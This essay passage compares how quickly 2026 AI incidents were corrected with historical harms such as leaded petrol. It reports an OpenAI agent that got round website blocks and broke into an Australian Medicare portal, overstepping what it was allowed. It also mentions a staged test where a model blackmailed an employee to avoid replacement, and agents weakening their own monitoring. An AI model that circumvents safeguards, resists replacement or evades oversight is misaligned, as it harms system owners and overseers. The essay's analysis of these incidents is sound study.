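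The effect also depends on who has the tools. Robert Kehoe defended leaded petrol for decades with industry money, and with modern AI he could have produced reassuring studies much faster, but Patterson could also have tested his samples and checked Kehoe's claims faster. If a few companies or governments kept the best systems to themselves, AI would probably shorten the correction lag for harms they wanted to fix and lengthen it for harms they profited from.

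## How quickly AI problems have been noticed and corrected so far

Several AI systems developed problems in 2026 that can be dated, so some correction lags for AI can be measured. These lags run from six days to several months. In the cases studied by the European Environment Agency, they often ran from 30 to 100 years, but many of those cases involved poisons that kill only after decades, while the AI incidents were sudden and did little harm.

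### Waymo's cars in closed lanes

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction site on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread on social media. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, which affected five of the 13 areas where it operates, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

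The state acted within six days, before anyone had been hurt, but the problem had started seven months earlier. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents from early April in which Waymo cars in California and Arizona drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving in May, updated the software and filed a recall in June.

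Closed-lane incidents continued after the June correction. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. When the department announced its ban, it said Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo has now recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and its only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

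An earlier fix may also have failed. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they were illegally passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator began investigating in November 2026 whether the software update had worked, since most of the violations came after it. A software update, like a law, corrects a problem only if the harm falls. Updates are easy to overrate because a company can send one to every car and announce that the problem is solved.

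California's regulator still had a great advantage over the police of 1906, who could hardly enforce a speed limit on thousands of separate drivers. One company drives every Waymo, so a single order covers the whole fleet. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and banned them until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, which puts the burden of proof on the company, as Winner wanted.

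The ban may also do some harm. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If they are even half that much safer on freeways, the ban protects construction workers but increases the risk to passengers who take an ordinary taxi instead.

### Two models switched off

The US government moved quickly against two AI models in June. Citing national security, it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. On 12 June Anthropic said it would "abruptly disable" both models for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The company still went further than the order required, presumably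 because it could not easily tell which users were foreign.

The government's order is hard to call a correction. It was a response to a possible danger, so there is no date of first harm to measure a lag from, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it made anyone safer. If the danger turns out to have been imaginary, the order would belong with the swine flu vaccinations on Hansen and Tickner's short list of false alarms.

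But the case shows how much control a government has over a model that runs only on its maker's computers. Officials can get such a model withdrawn worldwide by writing to one company, which they could never have done with leaded petrol. They have no such control over models that people have already downloaded.

### The Medicare breach

The best-documented slow case began on 18 June, when OpenAI researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicine. Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) that websites repeatedly blocked the model and that it looked for ways around the blocks. He said it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it read non-public files and wrote to the server.

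Emails tabled in parliament fill in most of the other dates, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports:

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
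| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. After recording the breach, it waited at least 29 days to tell Australia, and then emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The agency took about a day and a half to notice the email and four more days to confirm the fault.

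The damage was slight. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the files held aggregated statistics and no personal medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the delay utterly unacceptable.

More worryingly, Services Australia had to learn of the break-in from the company responsible for it. OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past runs. Outsiders can't review those runs, whereas Clair Patterson could measure lead without the Ethyl company's help. This lag could have been much longer if the company had never looked, or had kept quiet as Chisso did about its poisoned cat.

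On 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A week later, it told a parliamentary inquiry that it had taken measures to prevent a repeat. The Australian government wants a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation for this in 2027, so Australia's general response will come at least six months after the breach.

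Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. Later that month OpenAI described agents that had weakened their own monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, which give regulators evidence they can use. But they include only what the company found and decided to release, so they can't show how often its agents misbehave or how long an undiscovered case might last.

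### Whether people overread the incidents

The philosopher Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks the public has misunderstood incidents like these. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), his essay with the computer science student Nobel Suhendra, discusses two famous examples. In one, a staged test, an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced. In the other, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

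Archer sees a contradiction in the fear of a rogue AI that is intelligent enough to overpower everyone but follows an instruction so literally that it never notices when the result is absurd. When a plan keeps failing, a person can step back and ask whether it made sense, and Archer thinks a really general intelligence would do the same. He argues that language models can't, because they are "plot extenders" that only continue whatever course their instructions and context have set. He therefore thinks the incidents show the limits of AI's generality, though he agrees that AI still poses risks.

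This fits the Medicare breach well. The agent treated each refusal as a technical obstacle, whereas a human researcher would probably have given up or asked a colleague. Archer is also right that a break-in is poor evidence of a wish to rebel.

However, Archer's argument is much less reassuring about correction. A system that treats every refusal as an obstacle may treat safeguards as obstacles too, and the portal was just as vulnerable whether or not the agent understood what it was doing. The supposed contradiction also depends on how he defines general intelligence. A system could be very good at breaking into computers and planning ahead without ever questioning its instructions.

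A simpler reason for calm is that these incidents did little harm. The cars in closed lanes hit nobody, and the Medicare agent took only statistics. These were near misses, like the false nuclear alarms that officers caught in time. They are useful warnings but weak evidence that AI is already doing serious damage.

### Treaties, bills and opinion polls

Responses covering more than one product have been slower and weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

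The first version of the Montreal Protocol was also too weak, but it had deadlines for cuts, a way to tighten the cuts, and limits on trade with countries that stayed out. The Paris Call has none of these provisions, so it will be hard to tell whether a signatory has broken it.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. That would be faster than the response to the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments took more than two years after its discovery to agree on the Montreal Protocol, even though they had already begun negotiating.

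In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but Congress has not passed it.

Many Americans would welcome some slowdown in AI development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

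Public concern helped the Dutch parents who blocked streets in the 1970s. But speed governors looked popular in Cincinnati until the motor trade campaigned against them. The AI polls show that people are uneasy, but not how many would vote for a particular law once they had heard what they would have to give up.

### How fast AI is moving

A three-month lag matters more if the technology changes a lot in that time. One measure of the pace is pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In November OpenAI published its models' scores on the company's own code. From these, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

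By this measure, there was as much progress in the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email as there would have been in about 19 months at the earlier pace. If the new pace continues, the year that Guterres proposed would bring as much progress as seven years at the earlier pace.

These conversions are rough. The data come from one company and one kind of text, and a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed increase in a model's abilities or in the harm it causes. Nor do improvements in OpenAI's models make Waymo cars enter closed lanes more often. Still, the figure shows why a government that writes rules for the agents of 2026 may find companies using very different agents by the time the rules take effect.

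### Fast fixes and slow harms

On a hopeful reading, people now correct visible faults in single products much faster than they used to. There is good reason to expect this, because software keeps records that let investigators reconstruct an incident almost to the minute. Developers can also update thousands of cars remotely, and journalists and regulators were already watching for problems.

Companies sometimes corrected sudden harms quickly before AI, too. The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales after their workers were poisoned, and the Comet's manufacturer redesigned the plane after the crashes. Waymo is more fairly compared with cases like these than with asbestos, and that comparison would show a much smaller improvement.

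The 2026 incidents also don't show how quickly gradual disempowerment would be noticed or corrected. If people lost their leverage because companies and governments no longer needed them, there might be no single incident to film or report. No agency has a duty to measure human influence the way a California agency tracks cars in closed lanes. So it could be a long time before anyone agreed that the harm had begun.

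The period is also too short to reveal a long lag. Waymo's school bus recall, the oldest of these responses, is a year old. Any AI problem that will take ten years to correct is still unsolved, and perhaps unnoticed, so a list of completed corrections is bound to make AI problems look quick to fix. Someone who studied leaded petrol this way in 1925 would have recorded the prompt halt to sales but not the harm to children.

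These corrections also caused little disruption. California has not rebuilt its cities around driverless cars, so keeping 4,488 of them off the freeways meant longer journeys for some passengers. If such cars carried most commuters and few people still knew how to drive, the same order would keep many Californians from getting to work, and a regulator might hesitate for far longer than six days.
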